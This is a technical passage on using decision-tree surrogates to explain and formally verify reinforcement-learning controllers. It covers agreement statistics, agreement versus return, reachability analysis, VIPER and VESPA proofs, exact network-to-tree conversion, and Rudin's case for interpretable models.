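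REACT could still help to test a tree. Altmann and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with holes in it, always from the same starting square. The agent earned the best possible return from that square but fell short from others. Comparing a tree with its agent from starting positions like these would be a harder test than always starting from the familiar square.

### Agreement over a whole run

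Trees that copied the traffic study's feedback controller agreed with it at most about 97.5% of the time. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps contains 25 disagreements on average, if the states in the run are, on average, like those in the test.

Calculating the chance of a run with no disagreements requires stronger assumptions. If every step has the same 2.5% chance of a disagreement, independent of the other steps, the probability of 100 steps without one is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%.

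| Agreement | Average disagreements in 1,000 steps | Chance of none in 100 steps, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 50 | 0.6% |
| 97.5% | 25 | 8% |
| 99% | 10 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 90% |

Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent, because a car's state changes little from one step to the next. If pruning has removed the test that makes the tree brake behind a slow lorry, the tree will probably be wrong for as long as the car follows that lorry. On an open road, it may match the controller for minutes at a time.

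Suppose the tree and the controller agree on 97.5% of steps, and their disagreements come in stretches that last 10 steps on average. A new stretch then begins after about one in 390 of the steps on which they agree. The probability of 100 steps without a disagreement is 0.975 × (1 − 1/390)⁹⁹, or about 76%, compared with 8% if disagreements were independent from step to step.

When disagreements cluster, more runs are trouble-free, but the disagreements that do occur are more dangerous. If the controller acts ten times a second, an isolated disagreement lasts a tenth of a second, and the car will usually recover. Ten in a row last a second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 20 metres without the braking it needs. A study could therefore report the longest stretch of disagreement in each run as well as the overall percentage.

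Clustering also makes the agreement percentage less certain. With 10,000 independent states, a measured agreement of 97.5% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. If the states come from continuous driving with ten-step stretches of disagreement, the margin is about 1.3 points. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole runs instead of single states when they estimate the margin.

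All these figures apply when the agent chooses the actions. When the tree chooses them instead, distribution shift can raise the disagreement rate during the run, although later actions can make up for some mistakes. For example, a tree that starts braking one step late may brake for one step longer.

### When agreement and return conflict

Qian and colleagues report both agreement and return. They trained reinforcement-learning agents with DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and with A2C and PPO, which adjust action probabilities directly. They then fitted a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression to each agent's recorded choices. The logistic regression calculates a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest total. The linear regression calculates a single number and rounds it to the nearest action code.

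The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

| Task and agent | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
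| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Linear regression does badly because it treats the action codes, which are only labels, as quantities. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the agent fired the left engine in half of a group of similar recorded states and the right engine in the other half, the regression predicts the average, 2, which fires the main engine. Qian and colleagues attribute the regression's very low landing scores to errors that build up over an episode until the lander crashes.

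For the DQN lander, the tree agreed with the agent on 78.0% of states and the logistic regression on 73.0%. Yet the tree earned less than half the agent's return, while the logistic regression earned almost twice as much, so choosing a surrogate by return would give a different result from choosing by agreement.

Neither surrogate is a close copy of the agent. The one that earns 198.4% of the agent's return is even further from 100% than the tree is. Like Ringer and Tokic's tree, which landed better than its network, it must choose differently from the agent in states that affect the landing. Because it lands much better than the agent, studying it would not be a reliable way to learn why the agent lands badly.

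The logistic regression may have smoothed out some of the agent's erratic choices, much as pruning removed the human pilots' slips. Qian and colleagues describe this agent as one of their weaker ones, so it made mistakes that the regression could smooth out. The scores alone can't confirm that this happened, because they don't show where the disagreements occurred.

Percentages of the DQN agent's return also make it hard to judge the size of the gap, because a small difference can look large if the agent earned little. If the agent earned 50, the tree earned about 23 and the logistic regression about 99. If the agent earned 130, they earned about 59 and 258.

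The agreement scores are for full, unpruned trees. Such a tree should reproduce almost every row of its training table, because two landers rarely have exactly the same position, speed and tilt. A score of 78.0% therefore suggests that the researchers tested the tree on separate states or limited its growth, but they don't specify either in their definition of agreement.

The table omits the A2C agents for the two Atari games because each took only one action. One chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states of Ms. Pac-Man, and the other chose action 4 in all 278,159 recorded states of RoadRunner. A tree with no tests matches such an agent perfectly, so Qian and colleagues treat these results as uninformative about how well trees copy policies.

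They conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense if the tree will replace the agent, but if it is meant to explain the agent, a return far above or below 100% of the agent's is a warning that the two may behave differently.

### The same answer for different reasons

Even a tree that always agrees with the agent on recorded states may respond differently when those states are changed. Suppose a controller and its tree both brake in 100 recorded states. An engineer removes the other vehicle from each state and queries both again. The controller stops braking in 80 of the changed states, but the tree stops braking in only 20 of those 80. They now agree in 40 of the 100 states, the 20 where both stop braking and the 20 where both continue, because the tree mostly brakes for some other reason, such as the distance to the junction.

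The largest recent test of this problem used language models instead of controllers. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ask whether researchers can study a language model with open internals to learn about one they can reach only through a company's interface. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no". They then removed one sentence at a time and measured how much that preference changed.

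Models that gave similar answers often relied on different parts of the text. The similarity between each pair of models was measured by r², the share of the variation in one model's scores that a straight-line fit to the other's accounts for. The median r² was 0.718 for the answers but 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. When single words were removed instead, it was 0.719 for the answers and 0.168 for the effects.

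Part of the gap comes from pooling all the questions. Two models that both favour "yes" when the answer is yes, and "no" when it is no, will have strongly related scores even if their confidence varies independently within each group. Among questions whose correct answer is yes, the medians were 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for sentence effects, and among the others they were 0.407 and 0.429. Among only the questions that both models answered correctly, the sentence effects matched better than the answers. The study therefore shows that a single overall score for answers is a poor guide to agreement on reasons, but not that models always agree more on answers than on reasons.

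One model's reasons also matched another's better on some questions than on others. Chlenski and colleagues used an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, to predict which sentence in the passage most influenced GPT-4o. Its predictions were right 82% of the time in the third of cases where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, and 47% in the rest. They were no more accurate in the cases where Qwen was most confident of its answer.

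This evidence only partly applies to decision trees. The models answered separate questions, so no answer affected the next question. They were also built separately, whereas a surrogate tree learns directly from its target's choices. In control tasks, the closest evidence comes from de Haan and colleagues, whose imitators predicted an expert's actions almost perfectly but then performed badly because they relied on the previous action.

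Running the same test on a controller requires query access and realistic changes to the state. Removing a vehicle usually leaves a possible traffic scene, but changing one of the 16 unnamed numbers in an Atari agent's encoding may produce a combination that no game screen could produce.

### Copying the model and capturing the task

People sometimes use a surrogate to learn about the task as well as the agent. They might conclude from a driving tree that distance to the junction is what matters for safe driving. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, argues that a surrogate's close agreement with a model doesn't justify such conclusions. His experiments use linear formulas as surrogates for networks that predict numbers, not for controllers.

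Eshbaugh fitted one linear formula to a network's predictions of medical insurance costs and another to the real costs. He scored each with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always using the average.

| Model | R² against the real costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear formula fitted to the real costs | 0.78 |
| Linear formula fitted to the network | 0.67 |

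The formula fitted to the network matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92, but it predicted real costs worse than a formula of the same kind fitted without the network. A formula fitted to the network can repeat the network's errors and add its own, while missing the small part of the network's behaviour that made the network better than a linear formula.

Craven and Shavlik found the opposite. Their trees were more accurate when they learned from a network than from the original data. A surrogate can therefore do better or worse than a simple model trained on the task, and you can't tell which from its agreement with the network.

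Eshbaugh also trained a network to predict California house prices using only areas in the middle 80% of incomes. A linear surrogate matched the network moderately well, with an R² of about 0.65, both in those areas and in the richest 10%, which the network had never seen. The surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle areas, but 0.086 smaller in the richest ones. This reversal happened because the network predicted prices less accurately in the richest areas, not because the surrogate matched it any better or worse.

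Steady agreement between the tree and the controller on an unfamiliar road is no evidence that the controller still drives safely there, so an engineer would have to measure return and failures separately. This isn't a defect in the tree if the goal is to explain the controller.

### Checking for an exact match

A tree is exactly equivalent to an agent if the two choose the same action in every possible state. All the measures above would then match, apart from random variation between test runs. The two would also respond identically to any change in the state, and no test of inputs and outputs can show more than that about the agent's reasons.

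Whether anyone can check where the tree and the agent disagree depends on what kind of model the agent is. Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that comparing two decision trees is quick. If both trees test the same features, a program can pair each leaf of one tree with each leaf of the other and check whether their boxes overlap. Suppose one tree brakes within 30 metres of the junction and the other within 32.5 metres. The first tree's "drive on" box overlaps the second tree's "brake" box between 30 and 32.5 metres, so the trees disagree only there. Two trees with 385 leaves each have about 148,000 pairs of leaves, which a computer can check easily.

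The agent is rarely a tree with available code, but the method can also compare two surrogates of the same agent. An engineer who has grown trees from two recordings can list every region where the trees differ, then query the agent in those regions to find out which tree is right.

Checking a tree against a forest, which combines the predictions of many trees, is much harder. Vidal and Ferry cite a proof that even deciding whether a tree always makes the same predictions as a given forest is NP-hard. Programs can still solve this problem for some forests. One method they describe converts a forest into the smallest single tree that makes identical predictions. Another shrinks a forest by searching for an input on which the smaller forest and the original disagree, correcting the smaller one, and repeating until no such input exists.

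To prove that the tree matches a neural network exactly, a program would have to show that the network chooses each leaf's action everywhere in that leaf's box. This is also NP-hard in general, and most of the proofs would fail because a network's boundaries between actions are usually slanted or curved, while the tree's run parallel to the feature axes, which leaves thin regions of disagreement along the edges. It is more useful to measure those regions and check whether they include critical states.

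An observer who can only query the agent can't prove that the tree always matches it unless there are few enough possible states to test them all. LunarLander has six continuous features and two that are either on or off. Testing every combination with 100 values of each continuous feature would take 4 trillion queries, or about 46 days at a million queries a second. The tree and the agent could still differ between the tested values.

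Vidal and Ferry describe a compromise that requires an exact match only in plausible states, such as those that resemble the recorded data. This makes the check easier and avoids using leaves on impossible situations, such as two cars in the same place. But measuring plausibility by how often similar states appear in the recording may also exclude near-collisions, because a competent controller seldom gets into them.

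## Using tree surrogates where failures are costly

A tree that never accelerates towards an occupied junction can still cause a crash, for example by braking too late. To rule that out, an engineer has to work out where the car goes while the tree is in control. Formal verification does this with a proof that covers every starting state in a chosen set, including states that would almost never come up in testing.

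### Why a tree is easier to check than a network

While the car's state stays inside one leaf's box, the controller's output is fixed, so a verification program only has to work out the physics. A tree with 100 leaves therefore gives the program 100 cases, each described by a few inequalities such as "distance at most 30 metres".

A neural network can also be divided into simple pieces, but there are usually far more of them. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed set of positive units, the network's outputs are weighted sums of the state features. But 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of positive and zero outputs, about 10³⁰. Most of these never occur, and the main difficulty is finding the ones that do.

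### One step of a reachability analysis

Reachability analysis follows a set of states forward in time instead of a single state. *VESPA* (König, Marton et al., 2026) applies it to trees. Suppose a car must stop before a junction, and its tree has one test: brake if the junction is within 30 metres, otherwise hold speed. In each one-second step, the distance falls by the car's current speed, and braking then lowers the speed by 4 m/s until the car stops. An engineer wants to check that the car stops in time from every starting distance between 28 and 34 metres and every starting speed between 10 and 12 m/s.

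The program repeats four operations:

1. It cuts the set along the tree's thresholds. Cars within 30 metres brake, and the others hold their speed.
2. It moves each piece forward one step under that piece's action.
3. It checks whether any new box overlaps the unsafe region, which here means a distance below zero.
4. It discards any box that lies inside another box with the same action.

| Time | Cars that start within 30 m | Cars that start farther away |
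|---|---|---|
| Start | 28 to 30 m, 10 to 12 m/s | 30 to 34 m, 10 to 12 m/s |
| 1 s | 16 to 20 m, 6 to 8 m/s | 18 to 24 m, 10 to 12 m/s |
| 2 s | 8 to 14 m, 2 to 4 m/s | 6 to 14 m, 6 to 8 m/s |
| 3 s | 4 to 12 m, stopped | −2 to 8 m, 2 to 4 m/s |

Every car that brakes immediately stops short of the junction, but the last box for the other cars extends 2 metres past the line. At least one of these cars does enter the junction. It starts at 30.5 metres and 12 m/s, holds its speed for one step, brakes for two, and ends up 1.5 metres inside, still moving at 4 m/s. A tree that braked from 36 metres would stop all these cars in time.

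König and colleagues write the step as

Sᵢ₊₁ = Reduce( ⋃ f̂(b ∩ Rⱼ, aⱼ) ),

where the union runs over every box b in the current set Sᵢ and every leaf j. Rⱼ is the leaf's region, aⱼ is its action, f̂ moves a box forward, and Reduce discards the redundant boxes.

The function f̂ may include unreachable states, but it never omits reachable ones. For example, after one second the first box contains a car 16 metres away at 6 m/s, although that car would have had to start at 26 metres, outside the starting set. A verdict of "safe" is therefore a proof, but the engineer has to check an "unsafe" verdict by simulation because it can be a false alarm.

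The excess builds up over many steps, and starting from smaller boxes reduces it. König and colleagues divided the sets of starting states behind 21 apparent failures into smaller boxes, and in 16 cases every smaller box stayed safe for longer than the original. This leaves more boxes to track, and each can split again at every step, so larger trees and longer runs use up memory quickly.

### VIPER's proofs

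In 2018, Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to copy the controllers as decision trees, then verified the trees, starting with their robustness. A policy is robust to a change of size ε at a state if its action stays the same when every feature changes by at most ε. To find the largest such ε, their program measures how far the state is from each leaf with a different action and keeps the shortest distance. In the junction example, a car at 34 metres keeps the same action until that distance changes by 4 metres.

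Checking the robustness of the 769-node Atari Pong tree took under 3 seconds at each of five randomly chosen states. Reluplex, a leading network verifier of the time, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the same states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. Reluplex checked a separate network trained on the tree's features, because the network the tree copied takes images as input. Network verifiers have improved since, so these times are mainly of historical interest. Robustness is also a weak kind of safety, since a controller that always accelerates is perfectly robust simply because its action never changes.

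The cart-pole proofs come closer to establishing safety. For the single-test tree that balances a pole while moving the cart to the right, Bastani and colleagues used Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas, to search for a run in which the pole tips too far. Z3 showed in 1.5 seconds that no such run exists within the first ten steps of a 200-step episode. The proof replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation that holds while the pole is nearly upright.

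Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove stability, which means that the pole settles back to upright after a small push. Neither the network nor the tree that copied it was stable. Both still earned the maximum return, which only requires that the pole not fall. They therefore made a new tree by copying a conventional controller designed to be stable. This tree has two leaves, each with a linear formula for the force.

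The stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the balance point, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves, like the energy of a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl. The program found one in 3.9 seconds. The proof covers starts in which each of the four state variables is within 0.03 of zero, and it relies on a polynomial approximation of the physics. It applies to a tree that copied a conventional controller, so it doesn't show that copying a network produces a stable tree.

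### A fault that the network didn't have

The toy version of Pong gave the most informative result. A ball bounces around a box, and the player loses if the paddle misses it at the bottom. The network scored the maximum in 50 test runs, and the 31-node tree that copied it also played perfectly.

A proof that the tree never loses has to cover games of any length. Bastani and colleagues reduced this to proving that every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. If that holds, the ball will keep returning and the player never loses. The proof assumes that the ball always has a vertical speed of at least 1, so it can't drift sideways indefinitely.

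Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and misses it. Inspecting the tree revealed a region of states in which its action was clearly poor. Adding one test at the top of the tree, with a safer action for that region, removed the fault, as did lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either repair, Z3 proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses.

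The original network didn't lose in this situation, so copying it into a tree introduced the fault. An auditor who treated the tree's failure as evidence about the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network. The proof for the repaired tree doesn't apply to the network either. Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing whether the network loses in some other situation.

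### How far the 2026 proofs reach

König and colleagues show that a ten-step proof can miss many failures. They used VIPER to train 21 new trees to balance a pole, with limits of 2 to 128 leaves, and tried to verify each one for 200 steps, but none passed. They simulated runs from up to 100 million random starts and found real failures in 20 of the 21 trees.

One of these trees had a nearly perfect average return and failed from only 12 of the 100 million starts. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 0.01% chance of finding a failure, and a 95% chance would require about 25 million runs. A failure this rare hardly matters for a toy cart. But if cars approached junctions ten million times a day and failed at the same rate, there would be about one failure a day.

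The VESPA method also tries to repair trees. It begins with trees that learned the task by reinforcement learning, without copying a network. These trees are up to seven tests deep, so they have at most 128 leaves. When verification fails, VESPA traces the offending boxes back in time to find the states that lead to failure. It then starts half of the training runs in the next round from those states.

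For the valley-climbing car, the goal was to prove that it escapes within 200 steps from every permitted start. None of the 12 original trees passed, but after up to five rounds of training, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that did. For the pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no tree was proved safe for 200 steps. Verification ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs, and the trees' average return fell from 496 to 423.

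Most of the improvement came from training further and keeping only the trees that passed verification at least as well as before, rather than from the failure states. When König and colleagues ran the same loop with ordinary starting states, it still produced 46 proven trees for the valley car and at least 85.2 safe steps for the pole.

In their June 2026 study of drones that communicate, Farooq and Iqbal verified much larger trees, with about 1,800 tests per drone at a depth of 15. They calculated probabilities instead of proving that a failure is impossible. Their software translates each tree into a model for PRISM, a program that computes how likely events are in a random process. At each leaf, the modelled drone usually takes the predicted action but sometimes takes a random one. How often it does so depends on how mixed the leaf was on held-out data.

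A model of all the drones together would be too large, so PRISM analyzes two at a time. Adding up the collision probabilities of every pair gives an upper limit on the team's collision probability, if each pair's figure is right. Analyzing five drones took 52 minutes. The two properties that failed concerned performance. The team captured all its targets in 43.8% of episodes, below the required 50%, and the drones didn't divide up roles as often as required.

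The collision estimate for each pair depends on how the other drones behave, which Farooq and Iqbal estimated from 1,000 recorded episodes. Using half as many episodes changed the estimate by 0.08 percentage points. They calculate that if all 21 pairs in a team of seven were off by that much, the total error would be 1.68 points. They write that this still leaves the result well below the 1% limit, but the error alone exceeds that limit. Their simulations suggest the real error is much smaller, but this worst-case calculation doesn't support the safety claim.

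| Tree | Size | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong (Bastani and colleagues) | 31 nodes before repair | Never loses after repair | Exact rules of the game, minimum vertical speed |
| Moving cart-pole (Bastani and colleagues) | 3 nodes | Pole stays up for 10 steps | Linear physics, starts near upright |
| Valley car (König and colleagues) | At most 128 leaves | Escapes within 200 steps in 53 of 60 runs | Known physics without random disturbances |
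| Balancing a pole (König and colleagues) | At most 128 leaves | At least 92.7 safe steps on average | Known physics without random disturbances |
| Drones (Farooq and Iqbal) | About 1,800 tests per drone | 16 of 18 probability limits met | Grid world, estimated behaviour of other drones |

### When a proof carries over to the agent

A proof about a tree applies to the target agent only where the two are known to agree, but they don't have to agree everywhere. Suppose a reachability analysis shows that the tree is safe from every start in a set. If the agent chooses the tree's action in every state inside the boxes from that analysis, it produces the same runs as the tree from those starts, so it is safe too. Its actions in other states don't matter because it never reaches them.

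An engineer with the network's weights could use a network verifier to check each box. Some checks will fail near the tree's thresholds, where the network and the tree switch actions at slightly different points. For example, the network might start braking between 29 and 31 metres, while the tree starts at 30. The analysis would then have to follow both braking and holding speed for cars in that band. If all the resulting boxes are safe, so is the network. Neither Bastani and colleagues nor the two 2026 studies do this, and it could easily become as slow as verifying the network directly.

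With query access alone, an engineer can only estimate how often the two disagree. Farooq and Iqbal give the bound that follows:

p_agent ≤ p_tree + Hε,

where p is the probability of a failure during an episode, H is the number of steps, and ε is the share of states in which the tree and the agent disagree. Until their first disagreement, the two behave identically. The chance of any disagreement during the episode is at most Hε, and in the worst case every disagreement leads to a failure.

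For the drones, H is 200 and ε is 0.021, so Hε is 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless here, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. The tree's chance of collision is 0.3%. To guarantee that the network's is at most 1%, the tree would have to agree with the network in about 99.9965% of states. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 86,000 independent test states with no disagreements. A passive observer can't choose the states to test and may have far fewer than that.

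Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. They also report that only 7% of the disagreements occurred near a possible collision, which helps to explain why the tree's collision estimate was so close. The simulations are direct evidence about the networks and don't depend on the tree, but the tree gives auditors a way to look for causes. Farooq and Iqbal say that an auditor can trace the paths to collision-prone leaves and extract readable pieces of 8 to 15 nodes.

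### Running the tree, or removing the disagreement

The simplest way to make a proof apply is to run the verified tree instead of the network. The tree's errors in copying the network then matter less, because engineers can find them through verification and repair them, as in toy Pong. However, the tree may perform worse than the network. A compromise is to keep the network in control and add a shield, a component that overrides unsafe actions. König and colleagues point out that the shield must itself be provably safe and stay in place for as long as the system runs.

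Another option is to build a tree that is exactly equivalent to the network. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) do this in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* for ReLU networks that choose among a fixed set of actions. They calculate the tree from the network's weights, so they need no training data, and the tree always chooses the same action as the network. An engineer can therefore verify the tree and run the network.

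Suppose a network has one hidden unit, which computes 2v − d from the car's speed v and distance d and outputs zero if the result is negative. The car brakes if the output exceeds 5. The equivalent tree first tests whether 2v − d is positive. If it isn't, the output is zero and the car holds its speed. If it is, the tree tests whether 2v − d exceeds 5. For a larger network, the algorithm adds tests for more units, followed by tests that compare the scores of the actions. It skips any test whose answer follows from the tests above it.

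Earlier conversions could produce trees whose size grew exponentially with the width of the network's layers. Chang and colleagues prove that the size of their tree grows only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network on the valley car task, but only twice as fast on the pole task.

The tests in these trees each combine several features, so a tree that works well for verification may be no easier to read than the network. The method also requires the network's weights, so it can't be used on a controller whose manufacturer keeps them secret.

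### Rudin's argument for skipping the black box

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining an opaque model afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. She says people should instead design models that are understandable from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build anything else.

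Rudin's examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, but her argument applies well to surrogate trees. A tree describes its network wrongly wherever the two disagree. If they never disagree, the tree could replace the network.

Trees small enough to read can perform nearly as well as the best policy. Vos and Verwer optimised eight-leaf trees directly, without imitation, and in 8 of the 13 tasks these trees came close to the best policy of any size. In a robot navigation task, a tree with 7 tests did as well as a 68-test tree that copies the best policy exactly.

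In the other five tasks, the small trees scored between 0.43 and 0.70, where 1 is the best possible. The search hadn't finished on any of these, so better small trees may exist. The largest task had only 2,424 states, and the method needs a complete description of the task. These results support Rudin's view for small, well-understood problems, but they don't show whether it holds for a walking robot.

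It can also be hard to train a readable policy without a network's help. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with a method that trains a tree directly. On the cart-pole task, the directly trained tree scored 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs, while VIPER's tree scored the full 200. By 2026, König and colleagues could start from directly trained trees that averaged 496 out of 500 on a similar task, so this difficulty is now much less of an objection for simple problems. It never justified putting the network in control, because a designer can train a network, copy it into a tree, and discard the network, which leaves the kind of readable policy Rudin wants.

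Trees are easier to verify, but they still need verification because a readable policy isn't necessarily safe. König and colleagues could verify those directly trained trees for an average of only 63.8 steps before the analysis found a possible failure.

Rudin's advice is for people who choose which model to use. The roadside observer can't make that choice, and neither can an accident investigator or a regulator examining a product already on sale. They can argue that the manufacturer should have used a readable controller, but they still have to study the one it used.

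### Trees that inherit a proof

Control engineers can sometimes start from a controller that is provably correct by design. Synthesis programs divide a system's states into a finite grid, compute which actions are safe in each cell, and store the results in an enormous table. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier et al., 2020) turns such tables into decision trees that reproduce them exactly, so the proof still holds for the tree.

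One of Ashok and colleagues' examples is a controller for the heating in a building with ten rooms, two of which have heaters. The controller's table lists 52,488 pairs of state and permitted action, and an ordinary tree needed 8,648 tests to represent it. In many states more than one action is safe, so they let the tree-growing algorithm choose among the safe actions as it built the tree, favouring those permitted most often. This reduced the tree to three tests. It uses the temperatures of only two rooms, so the building needs two sensors instead of ten.

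This tree is small, readable and provably correct, so it supports Rudin's argument well. Producing it required a full model of the building and a grid small enough for a program to search. There must also be enough choice among safe actions for a small tree to exist.

A tree can work well beyond the cases it was computed from, but the proof that it works does not extend to the new cases. *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes via Decision-Tree Learning* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) computes the best policies for small versions of a problem, such as a protocol with two or three participants, then fits a tree to those policies and applies it to versions too large for any verification tool. The trees mostly did nearly as well as the best policy wherever the researchers could check. For the largest versions, the researchers can only argue that the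 same pattern should continue.

### From simulation to the road

None of these verification studies tested its proofs on a physical machine. Bastani, König, Chang and their colleagues used standard simulated tasks, and Farooq and Iqbal's drones move between the squares of a grid. Farooq and Iqbal expect continuous motion to make their models 10 to 100 times larger. They also warn that their results assume randomly placed drones and might not hold if the drones start close together. Ashok and colleagues' program can export a tree as code for a small embedded computer, but the guarantee still applies to a model of the building.

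In other work on trees, Bruninx and colleagues used a wind farm's records and Pace and colleagues used patients' records, but neither team let a tree control a turbine or a treatment.

Even if the tree is flawless, a proof may not hold for the real machine if the machine behaves differently from the model used in the proof. In the junction example, a car that starts at 28 metres and 12 m/s stops 4 metres short of the line, because braking removes 4 m/s every second. If a wet road halves the braking strength, the same car is 2 metres inside the junction after three seconds. An engineer can allow for this by having the program check every braking strength between 2 and 4 m/s per second. The original proof then fails, and the tree would have to start braking 54 metres from the junction instead of 36 to stop every car approaching at up to 12 m/s.
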